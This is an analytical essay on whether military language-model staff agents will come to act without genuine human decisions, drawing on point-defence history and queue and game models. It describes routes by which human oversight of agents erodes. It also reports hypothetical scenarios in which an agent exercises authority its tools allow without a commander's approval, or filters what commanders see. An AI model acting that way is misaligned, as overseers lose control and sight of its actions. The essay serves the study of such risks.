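# Will the pace of war turn language-model staff agents from advisers into actors?

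## What a military staff does and where language-model agents now fit

A military staff is the group of officers and specialists who gather information for a commander, prepare plans and turn the commander's decisions into orders. Armed forces have begun to give parts of this work to staff agents. A staff agent is software that uses a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to work through a headquarters task over several steps, with tools such as databases, sensors or messaging systems. Officials present these agents as advisers whose proposals go to a commander for a decision.

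Point-defence weapons, the guns and missiles that protect a ship or base against a missile in its last seconds of flight, can already fire without a person approving each shot, because the crew has no time to decide. Staff work usually takes longer: a campaign plan can take months, and even a hurried intelligence assessment may take an hour. But strikes based on that work can follow within minutes, and once sensors and weapons are fast enough, the people in the headquarters become the slowest part of the process. Tempo pressure, the incentive to shorten or drop human steps because they can't keep up with an enemy, a deadline or the volume of work, could therefore affect staff agents too.

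### The work of a headquarters

The basic structure of a military staff is about two centuries old. Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures*, an essay by a researcher and reserve officer, traces it to Napoleon's field headquarters and argues that staffs have since grown so large that each added person contributes less. A US joint headquarters, which commands forces from several services, has numbered sections, including J2 for intelligence, J3 for operations, J4 for logistics and J5 for plans.

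The intelligence section collects reports from satellites, drones, intercepted signals and people, and estimates what the enemy is doing. It also helps decide where to point the sensors next. Current operations officers follow the fighting, keep the shared map of friendly and enemy forces up to date, and adjust orders already in force. Future planners work on operations that may be weeks or months off, and many headquarters have a "future operations" cell that covers the period in between. A fires cell, usually inside the operations section, handles artillery, missiles and air strikes, which the military calls "fires". It matches weapons to targets and keeps strikes clear of friendly troops. Logistics officers track fuel, ammunition, transport and repair, and warn the planners when the force cannot supply a planned operation.

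A plan begins with the commander's guidance, which sets an aim, some limits and perhaps a date. The staff works out what the mission requires and drafts several candidate plans, called courses of action. It then wargames them, with some officers playing the enemy, and compares the results. The commander picks one or combines two. Planners write this up as an operations order that gives each subordinate unit its tasks, and the subordinate headquarters then go through a similar process. In *AI's New Frontier in War Planning*, an October 2024 opinion piece for the Belfer Center, Rich Farnell and Kira Coffey estimate that agents could save hundreds of working hours per planning cycle on these downstream orders alone.

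The commander makes the most visible decision, but staff officers make decisions too. An intelligence officer lets an assessment go forward, and a planner accepts an assumption about the weather or a port. A review step is any point where a person must examine an output before it moves on, and a staff has a great many of them.

The kill chain is the sequence of finding a target, identifying it, choosing a weapon, striking the target and assessing the result. Suppose an analyst sees what may be a missile launcher in a drone feed and checks it against other sources. An officer then writes a target nomination, a formal proposal to strike a person, object or place. Other staff officers and a lawyer review it, and the headquarters ranks it against competing nominations on a priority list. The fires cell pairs the target with an aircraft or a missile battery. A commander with the necessary authority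 approves, the order goes out, and analysts then study new imagery to judge whether the strike worked. These steps can take days for a fixed target such as a bridge, but the staff has to compress them for a launcher that will drive off in twenty minutes.

Software already puts much of this on one screen. The Maven Smart System is a digital map and targeting platform built by Palantir. The US military uses it in every combatant command, the top-level headquarters that run American operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes public demonstrations in which a user selects a target the AI has detected and compares nearby strike assets by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the strike and watch its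 effects.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that Maven and a companion data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds" during the American campaign against Iran (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He also claimed in the statement that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the Middle East command had fallen from weeks to hours. The two figures probably measure different parts of the targeting process. Neither measures how long a person spent on any one target, which would matter most for assessing human control.

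### How a staff agent works

*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase et al., 2026) describes a generic design and cautions that a deployed system may differ. The design centres on a model, which interprets the situation and chooses the next action. The model can call tools and use a memory, which holds the work so far and sometimes carries over from one session to the next. A person sets the goal through an interface and can override the result. A control program, the orchestrator, connects these parts. It calls the model, carries out the action the model chooses, and calls the model again with the outcome. It can also split a task and give the pieces to other agents.

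A planner might ask such an agent whether a brigade has enough fuel for a three-day advance. The model receives the question and a list of available tools, and it first requests a query of the fuel database. The orchestrator runs the query and stores the answer. On the next pass, the model finds that the stock figures are two days old, so it requests the latest convoy reports. It then runs a consumption estimate, compares the result with what the brigade needs, and either repeats the cycle or returns an answer. The planner has not approved any of the intermediate steps and may never look at them.

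Each step supplies the input for the next, so small variations build up. Richard and colleagues point out that two staffs could give a planning agent the same problem and receive different options even if neither staff made a mistake. The chain of steps can also make an early misreading hard to see in a polished final answer.

When a chatbot drafts text, a person still has to connect the steps of the work. US Space Command used AI in this older way at a planning event in November 2025. Oxford (2026) reports in *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning* that more than 70 leaders took part in developing the command's 2026 campaign order. Four teams, working with three AI tools, assembled doctrine and reference documents for the tools to draw on, tried different ways of prompting, and verified the output. A supervisory analyst in the operations directorate called the method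 "AI generated, human curated".

Palantir's software demonstrations fall somewhere in between. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, relaying a report by Wired, describes one in which the system alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity. The analyst asks a chatbot what unit it might be, and the model suggests an armoured battalion. The analyst can request a reconnaissance drone for a closer look and can ask for courses of action, and the model offers an air strike, long-range artillery or a ground team. Once a commander approves one, the software generates routes and assigns jamming equipment. A person prompts nearly every stage, but an agent could run through the same stages from a single instruction with very little change to the underlying technology.

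An agent's tools determine how much it can change outside its own workspace. An agent that can only query databases will at worst give bad advice. With write access, meaning permission to change another system, it can task a sensor, alter an entry on a target list or issue an order. The same model can power both kinds of agent, so a description of the model is not enough to tell what the agent can do.

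Airbus (2026), which sells these systems, says its goal is a mesh of connected agents at every level of the armed forces, from soldiers' handheld devices to regional headquarters. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that technical experts at US Transportation Command, which moves American forces and supplies, prototyped dozens of applications, including AI bots, during the Iran war. Stanley also lists a sustainment tool for the Pacific command and an "agentic" project with the European command.

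Stanley's largest figure is more than 60,000 agents deployed through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, but his examples search the US Code or answer questions about the law of armed conflict. These look closer to reference tools than to staff agents that plan an operation. The figure is good evidence of enthusiasm and of how easily personnel can now build an agent, but weak evidence about who decides what in a command post.

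### Agent Network and Thunderforge

The Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026 as one of seven projects under its January AI strategy. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, names Stanley's office as the lead and the Pacific, Southern and European commands as partners. The project builds on Palantir's work for Maven and on agent-coordination software from Lumbra, a newer company. Its agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department says that Agent Network does not autonomously select or strike targets and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

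So the agents can read a great deal, but it is much less clear what they can change. The announcement does not address write access, such as whether an agent may redirect a drone to fill a gap in the operational picture, enter a nomination on a target list or send a draft order to a subordinate unit. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that officials want the agents to recommend courses of action and speed up tasks that now require manual coordination across systems, starting with military decision-making and "predictive targeting". That coordination could mean anything from copying data between two screens to issuing tasks. The assurance about selecting and striking targets, even if taken at face value, does not cover most other staff actions.

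The Pentagon has also not published which models the agents run on, how many possible options they discard for each one shown, or how long commanders spend on the options they receive. No test results are public. It is unclear how far the system was in use at launch, since the department promises testing "throughout development and fielding". Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* cites an anonymous intelligence security official outside the programme, who said that tracking every agent's performance is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. This is one official's view of agents across the whole department, but it is in tension with the launch statements on oversight.

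Thunderforge is older and is meant for slower work. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, awarded Scale AI the prototype contract in March 2025. Microsoft supplies language models, and Anduril supplies Lattice, software that Defense One (2025) describes as combining data from drones and other sensors. The Pacific and European commands were to receive Thunderforge first. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), the military wanted technology that could take in and summarise large volumes of planning information, draft operations plans and orders, and wargame courses of action automatically. It was first to be used for developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre, and strategic assessment.

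The Pacific command planned to use Thunderforge in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its headquarters staff faces a simulated enemy. A command official quoted in the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* said the next phase would combine reasoning models with Thunderforge's simulation and its assessment of courses of action. In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, Scale AI now advertises a 36% cut in planning time, with results from both commands.

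On the available evidence, Thunderforge reads a wide range of material and produces documents and comparisons. Any order it drafts has no effect until an officer with authority issues it. The main uncertainty is its connection to Lattice. Software that receives sensor data through a link may also be able to send tasks back through it, and neither the companies nor the commands have made clear whether Thunderforge can. The contract's value is also undisclosed, as is whether either command has carried out an order it wrote with the system.

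### From decision support to autonomous execution

Officials describe both programmes as decision support, in which a system proposes and a person decides before anything happens. The alternative is autonomous execution, in which a system's output takes effect without a person deciding on that particular output. A human is commonly said to be "in the loop" when nothing happens until a person approves it, and "on the loop" when the system acts unless a supervising person stops it.

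People in the field use "on the loop" loosely. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) argue on behalf of Scale AI for moving commanders from "in the loop" to "on the loop". They describe the commander's new role as setting strategic intent and orchestrating the machine's logic, and present this as a promotion for the human, not a surrender of control. But setting the intent does not by itself enable a commander to stop a particular action. To do that, the commander would have to see the action coming and have enough time and authority to intervene.

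These terms apply to each kind of output rather than to the agent as a whole. The same agent might need approval for every target nomination but none for moving a surveillance drone. It is therefore more useful to ask how a given kind of output could stop receiving a real human decision than to ask whether a staff agent "is autonomous". There seem to be three ways this could happen.

**Formal delegation** occurs when an order or rule lets the agent act without approval. Tadross and Jonker describe an alerting system in which a low-quality sensor picks up an anomaly and "instantly tasks" a better one to investigate. A standing order permitting that would be formal delegation, and many officers would probably think it sensible. A software permission is also a rule, even if a technician set it. In a hypothetical scenario from Richard and colleagues, an agent reassigns units and exercises whatever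 authority its tools allow, whether or not a commander has authorised it. Contracts may also allow for formal delegation. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) cites an unnamed source who said that one supplier's agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. Such a clause implies that these missions could happen, and "oversight" might mean a person in the loop or on it.

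A staff agent can become an actor through **nominal approval**, in which a person still approves its proposals but lacks the time, information or authority to judge them. Richard and colleagues imagine an agent that continuously proposes new tasks for units as their status changes. The speed of the software, rather than the size of the staff, then determines how many proposals each officer must handle. If 120 arrive in an hour, one officer has thirty seconds for each, and the load is greatest during the heaviest fighting. Nominal approval is hard to detect because every proposal still carries a human approval, and approval rates also rise when a system becomes more reliable. A rate of 99% might reflect excellent proposals or an officer who has stopped reading them. The researchers suggest recording rejections and the reasons for them, which would help distinguish the two.

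In **upstream selection**, a person judges properly, but only among facts and options that the agent has chosen. In another of their scenarios, an agent maintains the map of a naval task group and decides which ships and aircraft to query, so it fills only the gaps it has identified itself. When the watch changes, it passes on its inferences mixed with actual observations, and the relieving officer cannot tell them apart. That officer may decide carefully and well on the evidence shown, but the agent's exclusions have already taken effect, and nobody decided on them. Upstream selection therefore counts as a route to autonomous execution, even though a person makes a careful decision at the end.

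Commanders have always depended on what their staffs chose to show them, and a tired captain also leaves things out, so not every filtered briefing is a loss of control. But when separate officers work on supply, strikes and reconnaissance, they have to reconcile their assumptions with each other, and a commander can ask any of them what they rejected. Richard and colleagues argue that this verification disappears when an orchestrator agent does the coordinating. Whether it does in practice depends on what the agent records and whether anyone has time to read it.

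The forecast question is whether, within the next five years, tempo pressure will lead armed forces to let consequential outputs of language-model staff agents take effect in real operations without a person genuinely deciding on each one. If so, the further question is whether this will happen by formal delegation, nominal approval or upstream selection. Consequential outputs include a sensor tasking, a troop movement, a target nomination, an order, or the removal of an option from the commander's view, but not a routine database query. The cause matters too, because an army that delegated only to save on salaries would not be repeating the history of point defence. The answer may differ by route. A government could permanently refuse to let an agent approve a strike, and keep its word, while the officers who approve strikes have less and less time to look at each one.

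## The historical case: how point defence came to fire without approval

The US Navy tested the Phalanx gun aboard USS Bigelow in 1977, and production began the following year. Phalanx is a 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, built to shoot down anti-ship missiles that have got past a fleet's other defences. Ships had usually divided the work of searching, judging the threat, aiming, firing and ceasing fire among separate systems. Phalanx does all of it automatically, according to GulfLINK, a Pentagon archive on the 1991 Gulf War. NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains American warships, explains that the gun is for responses that "exceed human reaction times".

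Phalanx also has a manual mode, in which the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and a sailor fires the gun. The crew chooses the mode from a local panel or from the combat information centre, the room from which it fights the ship. The later Ship Self-Defense System, which links a ship's radars to its weapons, can likewise either display a recommendation to engage or fire weapons and launch decoys on its own. In both systems, the same software can advise or act, depending on a setting.

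Aegis, the radar and missile system on American cruisers and destroyers, works at much longer ranges. Crews prepare its automatic responses in advance as conditional rules, which the Navy calls "doctrine". A Navy specification for combat-system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes doctrine that people enter by hand to select how a system reacts to threats. The specification covers ship combat systems generally, but investigators of a 1988 Aegis shootdown examined which doctrine the crew had entered and enabled, so Aegis evidently works this way. Someone therefore decides beforehand what will count as an attack and activates the rule. Who aboard may do so is harder to establish from open documents, but it is presumably the captain or an officer acting for the captain.

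Iron Dome, which Israel has used against short-range rockets since 2011, predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground. Public accounts differ on whether its crews approve every interception. Even if they do, they choose only among rockets the software has already picked out, which resembles upstream selection.

### How Patriot crews came to use the automatic mode

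The fullest public record concerns Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, worked on it from the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Its designers adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear warheads at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because it would fire only in a nuclear war, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where many friendly aircraft may be flying.

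When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. Upgrades from 1988 gave the system a limited ability to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 war crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley accepts that crews needed more automation against ballistic missiles, because the steps of an engagement are too complex and too fast for a person to take part in each one. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) gives total flight times of six to seven minutes for an Iraqi Al Hussein missile and three to four minutes for the shorter-range Al Samoud.

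The Army came out of that war very confident in Patriot. It kept the automatic mode while reducing its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper but, by his own account, had no effect. His *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) describes the move from manual control to supervision as happening "by degrees". The original restriction had lasted about seven years, until the first war in which crews faced a threat that suited the automatic mode. The Army then kept using that mode in conditions that suited it less well.

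### The time budget

Suppose a ship's radar first detects a missile at 25 km, roughly where a sea-skimming missile would come over the horizon. The missile would arrive in about 83 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in about 28 seconds at 900 metres per second.

The crew cannot use all of that time to think. The radar and computer must first establish a track and classify it, and an interceptor must then fly out and meet the missile at a safe distance. The time left for a person is

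(R − r)/v − t − r/u

where R is the range at first sight, r the distance at which the interceptor must meet the missile, v the missile's speed, t the time for tracking and classification, and u the interceptor's average speed. Take r as 6 km, t as 10 seconds and u as 600 metres per second. These are round numbers for illustration and do not describe a particular system.

| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 900 m/s |
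|---|---|---|
| First sight to impact | 83 s | 28 s |
| Last 6 km, too late to intercept | −20 s | −7 s |
| Tracking and classification | −10 s | −10 s |
| Interceptor flight | −10 s | −10 s |
| Left for a person | 43 s | 1 s |

In 43 seconds, an officer can say yes or no and perhaps ask one question. But a careful captain would want time for a second shot. If the crew needs five seconds to see that the first interceptor has missed, the first interception has to happen at about 10.5 km, which leaves the officer 21 seconds to decide. If four slow missiles arrive together and the crew fires once at each, the officer has about 11 seconds per missile. There is no time for a second shot against the fast missile.

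Phalanx has less time to work with. NavWeaps' *Description for Phalanx*, a page on a naval reference site, gives about 9,100 metres as the range at which the gun ranks threats in automatic control and about 3,600 metres as the range at which it engages. A missile covers the distance between them in 18 seconds at the slower speed and six at the faster. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy proposal, would have Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. In the example above, that rule would leave enough time to intercept the slow missile but not the fast one. The proposal accordingly excludes time-critical defence.

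So only fast missiles and large salvoes make it physically necessary for a crew to delegate firing. A crew that doesn't know whether it will face them has to choose the mode beforehand.

An air tasking cycle, in which a headquarters chooses targets, assigns aircraft and issues the day's flying orders, takes about three days, some 3,000 times as long as the slow missile's flight. But a long cycle doesn't mean that each target gets much time. If a headquarters put 1,500 nominations before a board that met for two hours, each would get about five seconds. That shortage of time would come from workload, and the commander could relieve it by adding reviewers or striking fewer targets, whereas a captain cannot slow down an incoming missile.

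### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew thought an Iranian F-14 fighter was closing on the ship, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, and a crew member pressed the button that authorised it.

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructed the events from the ship's data tapes. Seven minutes and five seconds passed between first detection and the decision to fire. Rogers knew of the possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds of that time, while he was also fighting Iranian gunboats and dealing with a jammed gun. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought Rogers really had less than a minute to decide.

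The tapes showed the airliner climbing the whole time, to nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired, but several of the crew recalled it at around 7,800 feet and descending. They had labelled it an F-14 because of a military transponder code that Aegis had not recorded. One sailor kept calling out falling altitudes that his own display contradicted. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously fits new data to what they already expect. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed on the altitude reports without checking his own screen. Another officer stood up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

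The investigating officer concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's computers. The investigating officer's superiors disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist believed that the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, given the short time and the uncertainty. These officers were judging fellow officers, so their conclusions call for some caution, but the recordings support the timings.

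The sensors were right and the people were wrong, so an advocate of automation could fairly cite this case. But it is doubtful that an automatic rule would have held fire. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and this one was flying straight towards the ship from an airfield that the Iranian military also used, without answering warnings. The rules of engagement also mattered. After an attack on another American ship, USS Stark, the Navy had given its commanders in the Gulf revised rules that did not require them to wait to be shot at before firing.

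The case is relevant to staff work because Rogers relied on what his team told him and had little time to verify it. Accurate data is of limited use to a commander who receives it through someone else's summary.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three aircrew. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its classification criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not only the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's friend-or-foe transponder had a fault unknown to its crew. The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes,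 and its main communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

The inquiry board said the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, while Hawley's 2007 report says it had under ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The board thought a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because Patriot would have reclassified it once its flight path changed. But the Army had trained these crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The crew followed the rules when it fired, but it had little information beyond the system's classification, so its approval was close to nominal.

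After this, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so they had the units put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but because the batteries were still in automatic, the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile to hit, the interceptor struck a Navy F/A-18. The order to "ready" was supposed to keep a human in control, but the officer had either forgotten or never known that it would trigger a launch. Staff officers could make the same mistake by approving a draft or a preparatory task when an agent further down the line has permission to act on it.

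An advisory panel to the Pentagon, the Defense Science Board (2005), concluded that Patriot's "largely automatic" operating protocol suited heavy missile attacks and was a poor match for this war. Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties through the same sky. The board also judged the missile defence a substantial success, since none of the nine caused damage or casualties. The error rate was tiny as a share of all sorties, but Hawley points out that two of the 11 American engagements hit friendly aircraft. That is 18% of decisions to fire, which is an alarming rate.

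Training had changed along with the automation. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent 12 years focusing mainly on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air had "atrophied". The MIT lecture adds that crews might leave the automatic mode on despite known problems with the radar because failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths, while a mistaken launch would probably kill fewer than ten people.

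Military policy already required "positive human control" of such systems. In Hawley's experience, officials thought little more than a "warm body" at the console met the requirement. He is a critic who had predicted trouble, so his account may be somewhat selective, but the Defense Science Board also called for more operator control.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Similar restrictions were still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017. Armed forces can therefore take back authority they have delegated. Doing so did relatively little harm in this instance, because no more ballistic missiles arrived during the campaign. Hawley doubts that crews could get permission in time if missiles did arrive.

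### What made delegation acceptable

Phalanx had been in production for 34 years when the Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012. The directive requires senior officials to review most such weapons before development and again before fielding. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), exempts systems used for "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that an operator supervises them, their targets are materiel, and they protect an installation or platform with people in it. Gregory Allen's 2022 CSIS commentary, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, describes missile defence as a kind of autonomous weapon that dozens of militaries already used and broadly accepted.

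The history and the exemption suggest six conditions that made delegation acceptable. This list is a reconstruction, and there is no evidence that any navy worked through one like it before buying its guns.

| Condition | Point defence | Staff work as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Physics sets the deadline | Holds for fast missiles and salvoes | Mostly fails, since people and workload set most deadlines |
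| The class of targets is narrow | Holds for Phalanx, less well for Patriot | Fails |
| The area is bounded | Holds | Fails, since a plan may cover a whole theatre |
| The defenders' own survival is at stake | Holds | Fails, except when the force is under attack |
| The owner can test performance | Holds in part | Mostly fails |
| An operator can switch it off | Holds, if the crew notices in time | Holds in part |

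The deadline seems to be the most important of these. A staff can often delay a decision, and the main harm is usually a missed opportunity. Exceptions include a launcher that is about to move and an incoming attack that the headquarters must answer. A commander could also shorten deadlines by promising faster strikes, but that is a choice another commander could reverse.

The next largest difference is testing. A navy can launch drones and missiles on a test range and count how many the gun hits, but nobody can run a campaign plan twice against the same enemy to find out whether another plan would have done better. Staff agents are also harder to test because their answers to the same problem can vary. Patriot shows why even feasible tests shouldn't be relied on too heavily. Operational tests had revealed its classification errors before 2003, but the Army neither fully corrected them nor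 covered them in its training.

A Patriot operator can abort a missile in flight, and Phalanx does no further harm once it stops firing. A staff agent could also have an off switch, but turning it off would not recall an order that a unit had already begun to carry out, or bring back an option that the commander never saw.

Deveraux (2026), in a monograph on how the American military should employ lethal autonomous weapons, proposes four pillars: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability. Certification and restrictions overlap with the conditions on testing, area and targets. Authority and accountability suggest a requirement missing from the six conditions, that somebody should have authorised the mission and be answerable for it. A ship's captain easily meets this requirement. In a headquarters, where an agent's output may pass through several sections before anyone acts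 on it, keeping one person responsible would probably take deliberate effort.

If these conditions caused delegation, staff work as a whole looks unlikely to be formally delegated as point defence was. But the conditions may have been partly a justification. Patriot crews used the automatic mode in 2003 even though the sky was crowded, the target class was ambiguous and the system's weaknesses were known. The time pressure was real in 1991, and habit and confidence kept the mode in use afterwards. A staff agent could likewise prove itself in a narrow emergency and then stay switched on.

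### Limits of the comparison

Point defence is only one family of weapons, and people discuss it in this context because delegation happened there. A fair test would also include cases where time was short but people kept the decision, as with nuclear retaliation. An American president might have only minutes to respond to an apparent missile attack, yet the decision to retaliate remains with the president. Safeguard's interceptors also carried nuclear warheads, but the computer mostly ran the battle after an initial human go-ahead. The weapon's purpose evidently mattered as well as the time available.

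The evidence is also skewed, because it is mostly American, some of it is still classified, and accidents are better documented in public than the many days when crews supervised automatic systems without incident. The older systems ran on fixed rules that engineers could inspect, even if the Army did not act on what its tests revealed, whereas nobody can read a language model's rules in the same way. That ought to make commanders slower to delegate to a language model, but it may not, since Patriot crews trusted software whose faults the Army had already seen.

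## The theoretical arguments for and against a repeat in staff work

Incoming missiles forced the crews of point-defence weapons to delegate, but most headquarters face no such physical pressure. People who expect staff work to follow the same course usually argue that when software speeds up everything around a human review, the review becomes the obvious place to save time.

### The bottleneck

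Suppose a staff takes 240 minutes to turn a new report into an order, and a person's review accounts for 20 of them. Dropping the review would save only about 8% of the time, and few commanders would take a serious risk for that. Now suppose agents cut the other steps from 220 minutes to 10. The review still takes 20 minutes, but that is now two thirds of the process, and dropping it would make the headquarters three times as fast.

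Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The part of a job that nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. With a 20-minute review, even instantaneous agents could make this headquarters only 12 times faster than it was at the start, and any further gain would require a shorter review. Tadross and Jonker have this limit in mind when they call a commander's manual review of every data packet "a fatal bottleneck".

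The percentage can mislead, however. A review that fills two thirds of a half-hour process does no harm if nobody needs the order for another hour. The agents in this example have saved 210 minutes, and the staff could use some of that for a longer review. The percentage also depends on where the process ends. If the order sends a brigade on a six-hour move, review is 5% of the 390-minute total. If the order goes to a rocket battery that can fire five minutes later, review is 57%. The bottleneck argument is therefore much stronger for fires than for moving large units.

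Staffs already drop slow checks, even without agents. According to Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), rigorous modelling is often the first planning step they abandon in a crisis, because the simulations that test a military plan can take days and need specialists to run them. Scale AI sells a tool meant to solve this problem, but the observation is plausible. It supports the bottleneck argument, but also suggests that faster software could restore a check that staffs now skip.

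### The queue

A headquarters handles many items at once, and its delays grow in a way that is easy to underestimate. In the simplest standard model of a queue, items arrive at random, one reviewer takes them in order, and some reviews last longer than others. The average time between an item's arrival and its clearance is

W = 1/(m − a)

where m is the number of reviews the person can complete in an hour and a is the number of items that arrive in an hour. Let m be 10, so that a review takes six minutes on average. With eight arrivals an hour, an item takes 30 minutes to clear. With 9.5 it takes two hours, although the officer's workload has risen by less than a fifth. At 10 or more the queue grows without limit. If 12 items arrive every hour, the officer will be about 24 items behind by the end of a 12-hour shift, and a new arrival will wait well over two hours.

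Real staffs would deal with urgent items first, but that only moves the delay onto other items. A rush may also end before the queue reaches its long-run average, but the officer still can't clear 12 items an hour.

There are four solutions, and the middle column of the table shows how each would change the two-hour delay at 9.5 arrivals an hour.

| Way out | Effect on the two-hour delay | Does a person still decide? |
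|---|---|---|
| More reviewers | A second reviewer cuts it to about 8 minutes | Yes, if the new reviewer is competent |
| Fewer proposals | Removing 1.5 an hour cuts it to 30 minutes | Yes, if a commander sets the limit; if the agent discards the surplus, this is upstream selection |
| Shorter reviews | Taking 47 seconds off each review cuts it to 30 minutes | Yes at first, but further cuts lead to nominal approval |
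| No review | No delay | No, this is formal delegation |

Adding a reviewer works best, but the headquarters may not have another trained officer. Shortening reviews is the most worrying option because an officer can do it alone, without an order, and saving 47 seconds removes three quarters of the delay. When arrivals next increase, the officer will be tempted to shorten reviews again.

Some shortening is harmless. In *Beyond ChatGPT*, a 2023 Breaking Defense article, analysts at the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, said that a person can check a draft in much less time than it takes to write one. That is probably true of errors on the page. But to find what the draft leaves out, a reviewer may have to repeat much of the search, so that check is harder to shorten.

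### Fear of a faster enemy

The competitive argument is that each side will drop its human steps because it fears that the other will. A headquarters could tolerate a slow review if no enemy could exploit the delay. Altmann and Sauer (2017) make this argument about weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. They expect speed to decide fights between unmanned systems, and cite the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who wrote that combat between drone swarms may depend more on having the best algorithms than the best aircraft. They also quote Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, who said in 2016 that the United States would delegate authority only where events moved faster than human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would then have to decide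 how to compete.

A small game with invented scores shows how this fear can be self-fulfilling. Two armies each choose whether to keep human review. If both keep it, both score zero. If only one drops it, that army gains 2 points for speed and the slower army loses 5, because an enemy that acts first may win the battle. An army that drops review also loses 3 points for mistakes a reviewer would have caught.

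If its rival keeps its review, an army scores 0 by keeping its own and −1 by dropping it, so it keeps it. If the rival drops its review, the army scores −5 by keeping its own and −3 by dropping it, so it drops it. Each army therefore keeps its review while it trusts the other to do the same, and drops it once it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its rival has done so.

That trust would be hard to establish. Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomy may be one checkbox in software, and that an autonomous weapon can look identical to a remotely controlled one. A headquarters would be even harder to inspect, because its orders would carry officers' names whether or not the officers had read them.

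Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) reason this way in *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* They warn that an adversary with agents would dramatically outperform Western decision cycles of 24 to 72 hours, and they describe the consequences of moving second as existential. Two of the three are executives at Scale AI, and the article discloses their commercial interest. It gives no figures for how fast any rival's staff works, and Scale AI itself describes many Chinese systems as immature and China's command culture as brittle. The fear could still affect policy, since each army's choice in the game depends on what it believes about the other.

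Armed forces also have reasons to keep people in the chain. Altmann and Sauer note that autonomous weapons could attack friendly forces faster than anyone could intervene. In the game, both armies keep their reviewers, whatever they believe, if the penalty for mistakes is more than 5 points or the penalty for being slower is less than 3. A drone swarm that reacts a few seconds late may be destroyed, but a staff that issues an order 20 minutes late usually loses much less. The competitive argument therefore seems strong for incoming attacks and targets about to move, but fairly weak for most other staff work.

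### Why human judgment might become more valuable

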